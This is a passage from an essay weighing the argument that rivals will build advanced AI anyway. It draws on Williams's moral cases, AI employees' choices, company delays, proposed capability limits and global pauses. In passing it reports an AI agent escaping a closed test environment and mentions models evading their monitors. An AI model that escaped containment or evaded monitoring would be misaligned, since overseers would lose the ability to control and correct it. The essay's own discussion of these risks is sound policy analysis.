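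The argument that someone else will build it anyway is stronger if a worse launch is certain. Everyone exposed to the careful company's system would then have better prospects than without it, so it is harder to say whom the company has wronged. A strict deontologist would still object to the company's launch. A moderate one might allow it as a last resort, but not if the company had made the worse launch more likely by joining the race or had ignored a chance to stop both launches.

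### What employees may do

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed an employee's version of the problem in 1973. George is a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the work will continue without George, and that whoever took the job instead would pursue the research more zealously.

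A simple consequentialist would tell George to take the job. Williams objects that George has a special responsibility for what he does himself, and would lose his integrity if he had to abandon his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans changed which choice had the best consequences. But Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In another of his cases, soldiers will shoot twenty captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of the captives himself, and Williams thinks Jim should probably do it.

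An employee of an AI company who can prevent a serious danger is more like Jim, but one who would merely work a little less eagerly than a replacement is more like George. Which comparison fits therefore depends on the job. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities may do something a replacement would neglect, while someone who makes training faster contributes directly to the race.

Safety work isn't always clearly distinct from other work, though. Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, was arguably crucial to making AI useful enough to sell. Someone who joins a company to make its models safer may therefore also speed up its AI development.

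The physicist Joseph Rotblat shows how an employee can take the argument from rivals seriously. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and he left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed, although many had joined for the same reason. An AI employee who stays because of a rival should decide in advance what news about the rival would justify leaving, since a good salary and valuable shares will make it harder to decide later.

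Employees also have more influence together than alone. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Leo Gao of OpenAI says that the world is in "a deadly race" that no actor is willing to stop alone.

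Signing required little sacrifice, because the signers asked for the option of slowing down later, not for any employer to stop now. But employees could demand a safer pace by threatening to leave, the same threat OpenAI's staff used to bring back Altman in 2023. It is reasonable to expect junior engineers not to hide dangers and to refuse tasks they believe would seriously endanger people, but not to expect all of them to resign.

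### How inevitable it looked in late 2026

Two announcements on 30 November 2026 tested the claim that nobody can slow down. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

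Anthropic's delay may postpone the danger very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continued, so most of the work that leads to better models didn't stop.

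Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic is trying a period of 14 days. Using a forecasting model, Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued this throughout the period of rapid progress, AI would take over nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later than otherwise. Amodei recommends a law requiring 60 to 90 days, for which the estimated delay is about three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

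The estimate of two or three days covers a delay to one stage of one company's work. It seems to support the argument from rivals, since even a costly delay by a leading company hardly changes the date. But it doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic stopped all its research, let alone if every leading company did.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, a preference that would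 make no sense if building it were inevitable.

Constantin also reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. So companies can stop when they think the danger is serious enough, even if they lose ground to competitors. But the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. For now, the proposal is evidence of willingness to discuss limits, but much weaker evidence that anyone will obey them.

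In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation can change what is profitable. He also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slower pace. That is a reason to distrust rules written by the leader, but not to distrust slowing down in general. When the head of a leading company predicts that companies will keep racing, he is partly predicting his own decisions.

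### Pauses and bans

If a ban worked, no rival would build the AI, so the argument would no longer apply. Bostrom describes the strictest well-known proposal, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. They propose no end date, though Bostrom thinks they would favour building superintelligence eventually.

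Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed and China were determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. A pause by the United States alone could therefore start negotiations but not replace them.

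Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but his reasons for slowing down now are close to Lifland's. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying AI's dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are worth studying and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan is for companies to admit outside evaluators, democracies to coordinate, and those democracies to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, roughly in that order.

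Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. The work could move to less scrupulous developers, or a country could sign an agreement and cheat, and either would leave the danger in place. An exemption for national security could shift AI towards destructive uses with less oversight. If a pause came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse a later one when it was needed. Regulation might also consist of paperwork that slowed useful applications without making anything safer.

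Even a successful pause could be dangerous. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended, before people had learned to live with weaker systems. Governments might enforce the pause with oppressive surveillance or make it permanent. Meanwhile, people would go without the help that more advanced AI could have given against other threats.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures are, and one could write an equally long list of ways racing could go wrong. He acknowledges that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could bring more money for safety research. The list is more useful for designing a pause than for rejecting one. For example, a ban that covers research as well as large training runs reduces the risk of a sudden leap, but it requires more intrusive enforcement. A time limit with a public vote on renewal would make a permanent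 ban less likely, although developers might wait for the ban to expire.

Campaigners can also win support for a ban in unfair ways. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggest allowing AI accidents to happen and using them to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred find this ethically doubtful and prefer to use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI. In the short run, this might mean speeding up automation and opposing policies that soften its effects, because workers "need to feel the pain". Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this strategy is ethically dubious, but argue that society usually permits automation.

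Society permits automation partly because it expects most people to benefit eventually. Here, campaigners would deliberately let workers suffer, without asking them, in order to stop the technology. They would then be imposing an unequal burden for the common good, which many of them accuse the developers of doing. They could organise workers who have already lost their jobs without trying to cause more job losses.

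### What a developer who uses the argument owes

A developer that builds highly capable AI only because others would build it anyway should welcome a rule that stopped everyone. It should support binding limits on its own work, even if it would lose its lead, and say publicly which limits it would accept. Amodei has gone some way towards this by proposing laws that would require risk assessments, independent tests and evaluators inside companies, and would limit the speed of progress. Lifland quotes him as saying that the government should also be able to block training or releases that present an unacceptable risk. This goes well beyond a general call for cooperation, but it matters more whether Anthropic will still support a particular bill when that bill would delay one of its own models.

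A developer that makes this argument should also publish its evidence, including how far behind it thinks its rivals are and why it expects them to be less careful. It should let outsiders check whether its own releases have sped up the race. If it argues that a rival would share the gains less fairly, it should make its own promise to share them legally binding.

Finally, the company should say when it would stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This leaves the judgement to the company, and it doesn't cover cases where AI could be built safely, but not as fast as rivals are building it. It would be more useful for the company to promise to stop if a specific test result occurs, such as evaluators being unable to tell whether a model is evading its monitors, and to let those evaluators decide when work may resume. The company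 should also commit to stopping if its main rivals verifiably do, because the argument that someone else will build it anyway would then no longer apply.
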